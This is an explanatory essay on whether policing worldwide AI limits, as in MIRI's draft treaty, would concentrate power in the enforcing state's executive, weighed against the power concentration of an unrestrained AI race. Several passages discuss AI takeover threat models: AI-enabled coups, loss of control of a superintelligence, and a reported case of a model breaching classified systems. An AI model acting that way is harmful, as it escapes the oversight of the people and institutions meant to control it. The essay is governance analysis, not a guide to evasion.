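# Power concentration inside a state that enforces global limits on AI development

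## What policing AI development worldwide would involve

Some researchers and politicians want governments to limit or halt worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. Enforcing such a limit requires finding the computer chips that can train these systems, checking how the chips' owners use them, tracking the people who know how to build frontier AI, and stopping those who break the rules. An enforcing state is one that uses its own agencies for this work, at home and abroad.

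The powers a state would need to police AI development worldwide could strengthen its executive and security agencies, weaken its courts and legislatures, or give an ambitious leader new means of seizing control. Dividing control of those powers might contain the dangers, or an unrestrained race to build AI might concentrate power more than any policing of it would. Much of the disagreement depends on which machines and people the state would have to watch, and which agencies would do the watching.

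*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full treaty text published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Its fifteen articles would stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for this MIRI draft agreement does not yet exist. They concede that it opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but think the present course carries more of that risk.

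### Why chips are the main lever

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. In training, a program adjusts a model's billions of numerical parameters until it performs well. Inference is the use of a trained model, as when ChatGPT answers a question. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The draft's unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022 that does about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.

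Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI by what it can do. But nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained, so they use compute as a proxy. Chips are also easier to inspect because they are expensive physical objects that come from very few places. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips that go into them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three firms dominate production of the specialised memory. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, but it has not yet changed this concentration much.

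Frontier training also takes thousands of chips, and a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and power draw. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors inside a site can distinguish training from inference, at least with the methods of 2025, because training needs much faster connections between chips. An owner limited to slow cables could therefore run old models but not train large new ones.

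Restricting chips works only while training needs a lot of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After four years at that pace, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would take little more than 10^22. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, which means policing people as well as machines.

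### The limits in the MIRI draft agreement

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need no permission. For post-training, which is further training of a model after its main training, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP. This limit is lower in order to address models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can try to stop people from improving them greatly.

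The main ban's threshold is well below the amount of compute used to train leading models when the treaty was drafted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Every leading developer would therefore have to stop making the kind of models it makes now.

Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) may be housed only in monitored facilities. This threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half of their top 8-bit speed do about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of that size could reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would reach the upper limit in under three hours. Hardly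 any individual owns 16 H100s, but a well-funded university lab might, since MIRI puts the threshold at about the size of such a lab's cluster.

Before a company could train a medium-sized model, its government would send the training code and an estimate of the FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's international staff, and give that staff supervised access to the training data. American and Chinese inspectors on site would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and both would have to consent in writing. During the run, the Technical Body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The head of the Technical Body could also change the FLOP limits immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and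 China, approved it.

### The powers behind the limits

Enforcing these rules would require seven powers. The draft does not name a national body for most of them, but intelligence and law-enforcement agencies are expected to look for chips, and each country must create or empower an agency for the research rules. Otherwise, the American bodies in the table are guesses based on the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite and on which bodies do the most similar work now.

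| Power | What the state would do | Body likely to hold it in the United States | People it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips (Article V) | Find and register every cluster above the limit within 120 days, and bring it into a declared facility | FBI and other law enforcement, with intelligence agencies | Data-centre owners, chip distributors, technicians, university labs |
| Tracking production (Article VI) | Follow each AI chip from the factory to its installation; block sales to countries outside the treaty | Commerce Department, which runs export controls | Chip designers, manufacturers and buyers |
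| Watching chip use (Article VII) | Post inspectors and cameras, measure power and network traffic, rerun declared work to check it | A new inspectorate on the pattern of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Cloud companies and, through them, their customers |
| Restricting research (Article VIII) | Decide which AI and chip research to ban and which to monitor | An office like the one that handles nuclear secrets in the Energy Department | Researchers, teachers, publishers, funders |
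| Tracking and interviewing researchers (Article IX) | Follow their employment, interview them, place auditors in high-risk organisations, punish violations | The agency that Article IX requires, with the FBI and prosecutors | Present and former AI researchers and their employers |
| Intelligence gathering (Article X) | Use satellites, intercepts and cyber tools; receive whistleblowers | National Security Agency, CIA and other intelligence agencies | Foreign governments and firms, whistleblowers, anyone whose messages the agencies collect |
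| Disrupting violators (Article XII) | Impose sanctions and visa bans; as a last resort sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware | Treasury and State Departments, Cyber Command, armed forces | Foreign developers, their staff, civilians nearby |

Nearly every candidate in the third column answers to the president. The partial exception is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up as an independent body. The inspectorate would be independent only if Congress copied that feature too.

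An international organisation could in principle hold the most intrusive of these powers, but the draft treaty leaves intelligence gathering to individual countries, while giving its Technical Body a large role in inspecting chips. Scher and colleagues considered it unprecedented to give an international body spying capabilities good enough to reassure the great powers. Each country would therefore look for violations with its own national technical means, the arms-control term for satellites, intercepts and other intelligence tools that states use to check on others. The Technical Body would collect what countries report and pass everything it has, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. This choice matters for domestic politics because it would give more work and more information to agencies that already operate in secret.

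The powers over chips mostly affect companies, and their precedents are fairly mild. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without federal meat inspectors on site. Owners would keep their chips, even if they had to move them. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to a chip that reports or restricts where and how people use it. Such mechanisms might eventually replace some of the inspectors, and might also allow remote shutdown.

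Policing research comes closer to restricting ordinary liberties. Article VIII requires states to prevent anyone within their borders from doing banned research, and it forbids assisting such research by funding, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it, inside or outside the government. They acknowledge that the constitutionality of that rule is unsettled. The research rules would affect anywhere from hundreds of key scientists to millions of people with some technical knowledge, depending on whom one counts.

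The draft's short deadlines also put pressure on domestic institutions. A country has 36 hours to acknowledge another's complaint and five days to explain itself, and it must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection. An executive can meet these deadlines, but a legislature generally cannot, and a court can only if it holds a special sitting.

### What could go wrong inside the enforcing state

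Checks and balances are the powers of courts, legislatures, auditors and others to learn what the executive does and to stop it. Both powers are necessary, because a committee that can cut an agency's budget has little basis for doing so if it cannot find out what the agency does. To protect sensitive findings about researchers, the draft by Scher and colleagues suggests a rule common in intelligence-sharing, which bars an agency from passing on what a partner has given it without the partner's permission. They note that the rule may keep the information even from oversight bodies.

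A coup is an unlawful seizure of state power, typically by soldiers or officials who already control part of the state. In a self-coup, a sitting leader seizes power unlawfully, for example by shutting down the legislature or staying on after losing an election. Plotters of either kind usually need many people to cooperate, such as troops who obey, clerks who process the orders, and police who look away. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems replace people whose cooperation would otherwise be needed.

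Enforcement could also shift power lawfully, without a coup. A legislature may give an agency wide authority, renew it each year with less attention, and find after a decade that it no longer understands what it has authorised. Evidence that enforcement encourages this kind of drift does not show that it makes a coup likely, and safeguards that work well against one might do little about the other.

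### Halt regimes and monopoly regimes

The term "global limits on AI" covers two different arrangements. A halt regime forbids everyone, including the enforcing state, to train AI beyond a set limit. A monopoly regime forbids others to build frontier AI while the enforcing state, or a project it licenses, continues to build it. The MIRI draft agreement is a halt regime. Scher and colleagues list "race ahead while slowing opponents" among the rival plans, citing Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. If such a plan succeeded completely, it would produce a monopoly regime.

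A global halt and a monopoly regime both need agencies that can find chips and stop violators. Under a monopoly, the same government also owns or licenses the best AI, and its lead over everyone else, including its own citizens, grows for as long as the ban on others holds. A president who controlled both the inspectors and the only frontier model would have far better means for an AI-enabled coup than one who controlled only the inspectors. Under a halt, foreign inspectors have a right to enter the enforcing state's data centres, and people outside the government have reason to look for a secret government project because it would be a violation. Under a monopoly, the agencies would instead keep outsiders away from the government's project and treat secrecy about it as good security.

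A treaty that bans further AI training would not delete existing models. The state would keep the AI it had when the halt began, which may already be powerful. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 opinion article in Persuasion, quoted the head of the National Security Agency as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A later halt would leave the state with more capable AI.

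The line between the two regimes can also blur over time. The MIRI draft agreement allows exemptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses that the Technical Body considers safe. It permits lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, because armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. Scher and colleagues also suggest a globally monitored project to develop AI as one condition for ending the halt. Each provision has a sensible purpose, but a government that wanted to turn a halt into a private monopoly would probably start with its own military data centres, where outside inspection is weakest.

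### The position in December 2026

No state polices AI development worldwide today, and the United States, which would be central to any attempt, has rejected the idea. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, President Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's current term for AI in general. Washington and Beijing had agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought it might carry notices of accidents but did not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive rules.

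On 21 September, 22 political leaders from other governments went further, calling for common standards and asking the members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could verify compliance. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Neither the United States nor China signed the statement.

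In the United States, stricter controls on AI remain proposals. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, described a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. On 30 November, Amodei published a milder outline that would let the government block unsafe models. He rejects a full halt as infeasible and undesirable, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported renewed calls for the ban in response. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that it was still unclear what the new Congress would do about AI. The more immediate push, from both parties, was for stricter chip export controls.

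Export controls are the closest thing to an enforcement power already in use. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the administration used them to bar foreign nationals from the models, and Persuasion reported that this forced the company to disable both. The controls restricted access to finished models and did not limit training, but the episode shows that the executive could use existing powers to take a frontier system out of service.

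In October Trump put a new "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described its brief as outreach to companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The Justice Department followed with a task force that includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* reported that its founding memorandum refers to protecting American leadership in AI and avoiding burdensome regulation, so neither office exists to hold AI development back. But if a later administration decided to do that, intelligence officials and prosecutors would already be running the government's AI work.

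## The view that enforcement would endanger free government

Many opponents of strict global limits accept that advanced AI could be dangerous. They object that the agencies needed to hold everyone below a limit would be dangerous as well, and perhaps harder to get rid of. Several writers have contributed to this argument, though not all of them share its conclusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), described the policing that a sufficiently destructive technology would call for, without opposing it. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that licensing and surveillance of AI development would concentrate power disastrously. Joined together, such claims lead from enforcement to concentrated power in five steps:

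1. A single undetected violation could be catastrophic, so governments treat every violation as intolerable. Of a technology that would let one person start a pandemic and kill billions, Bostrom writes that it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to control its citizens closely enough.
2. To catch every violation, the state must watch almost everyone able to commit one. Howard thinks full compliance would take "global surveillance of all computers".
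3. The watchers need secrecy and speed. A government that explains exactly what it is looking for may spread the dangerous knowledge, and Bostrom describes cases in which it would have only hours or days to act.
4. Secrecy and speed favour the executive, because courts and legislatures deliberate slowly and cannot check what they cannot see.
5. Nobody knows when the danger will pass, so nobody sets a date for the powers to end. Bostrom quotes a 2013 warning by Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, that an architecture of surveillance, "once established, would be difficult to dismantle".

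Neither Bostrom nor Howard gives an argument that secrecy leads to greater executive power. The short deadlines and reliance on intelligence agencies in the MIRI draft agreement give that claim some support. The draft's ban is also open-ended.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, countries have no dependable way to solve problems that need joint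 action, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

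Bostrom illustrates what a black ball might do by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Governments would try to ban nuclear physics without being able to explain why, and some of the students barred from the subject would guess the secret. After a few cities were destroyed, the authorities would confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants and raid homes. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom considers this a matter of luck.

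His general remedy combines stronger global governance with "preventive policing", meaning the ability to stop any individual or small group, with extremely high reliability, from carrying out a highly illegal act. In the most intensive version, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck. Its cameras and microphones upload encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to an officer at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer through the device or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that already have adequate sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold names and faces until they are needed for an investigation, and software and human supervisors monitor the officers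 for abuse.

Bostrom assumes a future price for the tag of about $140 per person per year. At that price, he writes, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1 per cent only if GDP is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. Whatever the exact share, expense would no longer protect people from total surveillance at anything near that price.

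Bostrom devised the tag for what he calls Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, and not as a plan for controlling AI. He places a race to build superintelligence under Type-2a, where a few powerful actors have strong incentives to take dangerous risks. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help much in such cases. It might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he thinks it equally plausible that stronger states would fight worse wars. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom from the standpoint of political liberty, wrote that critics often misread him, and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only in a case like the engineered pandemic.

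Bostrom also describes the dangers of his own remedy. Better social control could help despots survive rebellions, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Even a surveillance system that officials built in advance and kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone might later activate it. He suggests a system that needs permission from several independent parties to operate and shows officials only the information they need for a legitimate purpose. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more reckless one begun in a crisis. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" between the benefits and dangers of strong policing and global governance.

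### Whether limits on AI need mass surveillance

Howard states this view most directly, in a response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is incapable of harm, just as nobody can make such a computer or pen. A government that wants to guarantee safety must therefore prevent people from obtaining the model itself and from training their own. Volunteers could train one by pooling their home computers, as they had already done for scientific projects such as Folding@home. In 2023, he writes, more of the world's computing capacity was used for games than for AI. He quotes Yo Shavit, an AI policy expert who has studied how chips could report their use, as saying that exhaustive enforcement would require policing personal computers and would be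 "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard agrees that it would be unacceptable, but thinks that nothing less would work.

His conclusion follows only if scattered home computers can train a dangerous model. Even the largest cluster that the MIRI draft agreement leaves unmonitored would need two years to reach the main training limit, and home computers exchange data far more slowly than chips in a data centre. Better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, so a state that wanted to keep the same safety margin would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines.

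Howard would avoid the problem by regulating how people use AI. He favours liability for harm, checks on AI systems connected to sensitive infrastructure such as chemical laboratories, and openly available models that let more people find and counter threats. He also thought there was time to wait, citing an estimate of less than a 1 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2043. His approach depends on the view that a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. People who fear losing control of a superintelligence during its development reject that view and think rules about use would come too late.

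Surveillance could also spread beyond what enforcement strictly requires because it becomes cheaper. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines what governments might do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that performs as well as highly skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Police now mostly review camera recordings after someone reports a crime, but AI could watch the feeds continuously. Bullock and colleagues expect cheaper monitoring to cover more activities and to bring stricter punishment of small offences, which could end in "perfect enforcement". Their example is the 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software for rolling slowly through stop signs. Human drivers regularly do this at empty junctions and officers can let it pass, but regulators could see every instance in the software. An inspectorate for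 AI might likewise start by monitoring giant training runs and end up pursuing every minor breach by a university laboratory.

### Whether enforcement would shift power to the executive

Howard does not make this claim. He argues that power would go to the few companies with full access to the best models and to the licensing board, which would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Everyone else would have to use a restricted service, and the companies would know more than the governments trying to regulate them. This argument applies better to a licensing system or a monopoly regime than to a halt. Under a halt, nobody could gain power from a licence to train stronger models, although the owners of the strongest existing models would keep their advantage.

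Bullock and colleagues come closer to the claim. They borrow Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor" between a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to suppress society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. Both the state and private groups keep trying to gain power, so a society stays free only while each can resist the other. AGI could upset the balance by giving governments cheap surveillance and automated officials, or by giving private groups capabilities that overwhelm the government. They suggest that the centralisation of control may be the most important way automated government could harm people. They expect very few people to end up making the decisions unless someone deliberately designs ways for others to take part.

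This framework only partly supports the critics of enforcement. New agencies would strengthen the state against AI companies and researchers, and might push it towards despotism. But a halt would also prevent the state from using more capable AI itself, and would stop the spread of private systems that might otherwise leave the government too weak to protect anyone. Enforcement is therefore more dangerous for people whose government already dominates private life than for those whose government can barely restrain its largest companies.

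Howard Morland, whom Bostrom cites, linked secrecy to unaccountable power in the late 1970s, when he wrote about the secrets of the hydrogen bomb for the American magazine The Progressive. He argued that when a few experts can declare a topic off limits, the nuclear establishment can carry on as it pleases. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* argues more broadly that people give a powerful monopoly the job of protecting them, but it rarely stays within its limits, and checks and balances last only for a while. Without some qualification, that reasoning would count against every army and police force. The claim about AI needs narrower support, namely that the enforcement agencies would answer mainly to the president and that judges and legislators would see too little of the work to stop abuses. In the United States, the present arrangement of agencies makes both fairly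 likely, but Congress could change it by law.

### Whether tyranny would become permanent

*The totalitarian threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, makes the best-known version of this claim, though about world government rather than AI. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. In a post on Econlib (2008), he repeated the estimate, acknowledged the guesswork in it, and added that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophes "could easily be paving the way for the greater threat of totalitarianism".

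His reasoning, which he had outlined on Econlib (2005), is that a totalitarian state can outlive its founders only if their successors remain committed to it. While free countries exist, the state must either let its future leaders learn from those countries, which demoralises them, or fall dangerously behind. A single world government would have no free rivals. Caplan therefore called movement toward one the great political danger, and any technology that helps to solve the succession problem the great technological danger.

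A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, guessed that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent even under a world government, but thought the consequences bad enough to justify concern. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people could not "vote with their feet" against a government that ruled everywhere.

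The investor Peter Thiel applied the same fear to AI in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. He said that people who worry about nuclear war, climate change or AI tend to propose some form of world government. He wondered whether a government strong enough to control all the world's computers would be any better than those dangers, and suggested that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Thiel thus assumes that enforcement needs mass surveillance, and adds that it leads to a world state. He co-founded Palantir, which makes software used by intelligence agencies and police forces, so he does not object to all state surveillance.

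A halt treaty, however, is not a world government. Tyranny could become permanent only if the enforcement powers survived every change of government and no free country remained outside to offer a better example or take in dissidents. Under the MIRI draft agreement, member states would keep their own governments and police, so an American dissident could still escape the American government by moving abroad, although an American researcher could not escape the research ban by moving to another member country.

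By Caplan's reasoning, a halt to AI development could raise or lower the risk of tyranny. It would relieve closed states of the need to keep up with free ones in AI, which is part of the pressure he relies on to weaken them. It would also hold back a technology that might let a ruling group stay in power without loyal successors. His 5 per cent estimate of the risk of tyranny does not settle much. Anyone who counts that risk against enforcement must also count a similar risk of catastrophe from AI in its favour, then estimate how much enforcement changes each one.

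Opposing world government also does little to protect people from their own country's agencies. When President Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI in November 2026, he was refusing rules from abroad. A government can refuse such rules and still give its intelligence services every power that Howard and Caplan fear, with no foreign inspectors there to notice the abuse.

### Whether the argument condemns all arms control

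Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties also rely on inspectors, secret intelligence and threats against violators, and many democracies have helped to enforce them for decades and remained democracies. Critics who argue that enforcing a global ban leads to tyranny would seemingly have to oppose these treaties too.

The critics can reply that arms control usually either tolerates some cheating or has a bottleneck that makes cheating hard. Bostrom makes the first point about a severe form of global warming. Dangerous emissions take time to build up and governments can punish polluters afterwards, so "it is tolerable if a few of them slip through the cracks". Nuclear weapons have a bottleneck. Bomb material is so hard to produce that inspectors can concentrate on reactors and enrichment plants and leave ordinary households alone. Nine states have the bomb and, as far as anyone knows, no private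 group has ever had one. The argument that enforcement leads to tyranny therefore applies fully only to a ban on something that people can easily hide and that governments cannot tolerate even once.

AI development is harder to control than enriched uranium but easier to control than glass and batteries. Advanced chips and large data centres are traceable enough that enforcing a treaty signed today would resemble nuclear inspection in many respects. The main limit in the MIRI draft agreement is also low enough that one small breach would be unlikely to produce a superintelligence. But a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents, small enough to be hard to find, could reach that limit in about four months. The draft's research rules would also affect teaching and publishing, which nuclear inspectors mostly leave alone. If algorithms keep improving and a government keeps lowering its limits in response,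 the treaty would become less like those that democracies have lived with and more like the kind that Howard fears.

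## The view that an unrestrained race would concentrate power more

Supporters of a halt can accept much of the case against enforcement and still think an unrestrained race would be worse. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse centralized AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". They say a private company would probably build superintelligence, perhaps with government agencies as partners, with little public oversight, and that "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. They give no source for that number, which presumably refers to the people at the top of one company or project who could direct the system.

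The reply combines four claims. The first is that, without a halt, somebody will build superintelligence before there are institutions fit to govern it. The second is that its owners can control it, and the third is that this control gives them a decisive advantage, meaning so much economic, military or technological power that nobody can stop them. The fourth is that a halt would give people time to build better institutions. Scher and colleagues hedge the second and third claims, writing only that superintelligence may give its owners this advantage if someone manages to align it, which means making it pursue the goals its developers intend.

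They also point out that many of the enforcement powers are not new. The American government already has nuclear controls and conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. This makes the increase in state power smaller than it first looks, but it might also be a reason not to give that government more power.

### Control of a superintelligence

The same researchers doubt that anyone could align a superintelligence soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda by two of the draft's four authors, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence arrives in the near term. In their scenario where a government project succeeds, they call its system "miraculously" aligned. An AI that had taken power from humanity would leave no president or chief executive in charge, so the warning about 1 to 10 rulers and the warning about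 extinction describe different futures.

The warnings about extinction and about rulers are compatible, because whoever builds a superintelligence must either lose control of it or keep control, and both could be terrible. But the more likely one outcome is, the less likely the other. If the owners had a one-in-ten chance of keeping control, the risk that they would rule through a superintelligence could not exceed 10 per cent, however certain the rest of the argument was. If they had a nine-in-ten chance, the warning about rulers would be much stronger and the warning about extinction much weaker.

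Someone as pessimistic about controlling AI as Barnett and Scher can still favour a halt, since extinction is worse than most tyrannies, but should admit that enforcement might increase the risk of tyranny and be worth it anyway. Someone who expects AI to be easy to control has more reason to fear its owners, but can also consider other remedies, such as laws that spread control of the system among many people.

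The comparative case is easier to defend if it concerns weaker AI. Scher and colleagues warn that governments could concentrate power to an extreme degree by using AI tools for mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression. Owners can control such tools, and a ruler who uses them at home needs to overpower only the country's own citizens, not every rival state. A race would keep improving the tools, perhaps for years before anyone lost control of AI, while a halt would leave governments with roughly the tools they have now. This version of the argument does not depend on solving alignment, but it also gives less reason to expect that a handful of people would rule the world permanently.

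### The MIRI authors' own ratings

Barnett and Scher compared four ways AI development might go and rated each for several risks. One was harmful lock-in, in which the world becomes stuck with bad values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Countries jointly stop frontier development | Low | Medium |
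| Light touch | Private companies compete with little government intervention | High | Medium |
| US national project | The American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | High |
| Threat of sabotage | Great powers keep AI weak by threatening each other's projects | Medium | Medium |

Barnett and Scher gave a halt and lightly regulated competition the same rating for lock-in. Six months later, in the draft agreement, they and two colleagues said the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism than a halt. The earlier ratings may still be consistent with this, because Barnett and Scher do not expect light regulation to last. They think governments will become more involved in AI development as AI becomes important to their armed forces, and one possible result is the national project that they rated worst.

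If so, much of the danger comes from a government that joins the race, and many critics of enforcement would oppose that government too. The national project is close to a monopoly regime. The ratings therefore give a clear reason to prefer a halt over a monopoly, but a much weaker reason to prefer a halt over competition among private companies. The ratings are also the authors' own judgements on a three-step scale. A definition that refers to the whole world could miss one enforcing state sliding into authoritarian rule.

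### How contested the frontier is

No company's models appear to be pulling away from the rest, which suggests that the race is not yet producing a single winner. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks.

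That count makes the contest look more open than it was. Epoch AI treats any increase in score as a change of lead, even one within the margin of error. In its data from June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but in a later edition Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8. Companies also often beat their own records. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, from September 2024 to June 2026. OpenAI made ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. The lead passed between companies only five times in those 21 months.

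Still, no developer had pulled clearly ahead by late 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. The leader also depended on the field. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Claude Fable 5.1 was better at programming.

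Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). That gain equals about four months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within eight days of Claude Fable 5.2 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

Open-weight models spread capability further, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long such models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap is wider for hacking, where the best open-weight model trails by six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

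The overall gap between American and Chinese models may also be growing. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Tighter American export controls have made chips harder to rent, and American companies have made it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs.

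The supply of open models depends on a few companies and governments. The research firm RedMonk found that nearly all of the largest and best ones come from China, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta, once the main American supplier, has turned to closed models, and developers now generally wait longer after announcing a model to publish its parameters. In July the White House suggested that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. If it did, Americans who wanted an open model might have to accept one about six months behind the frontier.

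Competition among companies also disperses power only weakly. If three companies shared the lead and ten people controlled each, thirty people would be in charge. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. By the count that Bogaart and colleagues cite, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has also gone there since 2022. A close race between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI makes it harder for any one of them to dominate the others, but it does less to restrain the American government, which has legal authority over all three.

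### How a short lead could become decisive

A lead of a few months matters little while progress is steady, because rivals soon catch up. It would matter much more if AI took over AI research. If a company were three months ahead and its newest model made its research ten times faster, it would make thirty months of progress at the old pace before the next company reached the same point. That is 35 points on Epoch AI's index, almost the whole distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Past leads of seven weeks are therefore weak evidence of what would happen in that case.

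AI systems already do part of this research, though people remain central to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October 2026 the systems' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight. These are OpenAI's measurements of its own systems. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, at 79 per cent for tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent for those that involved launching one.

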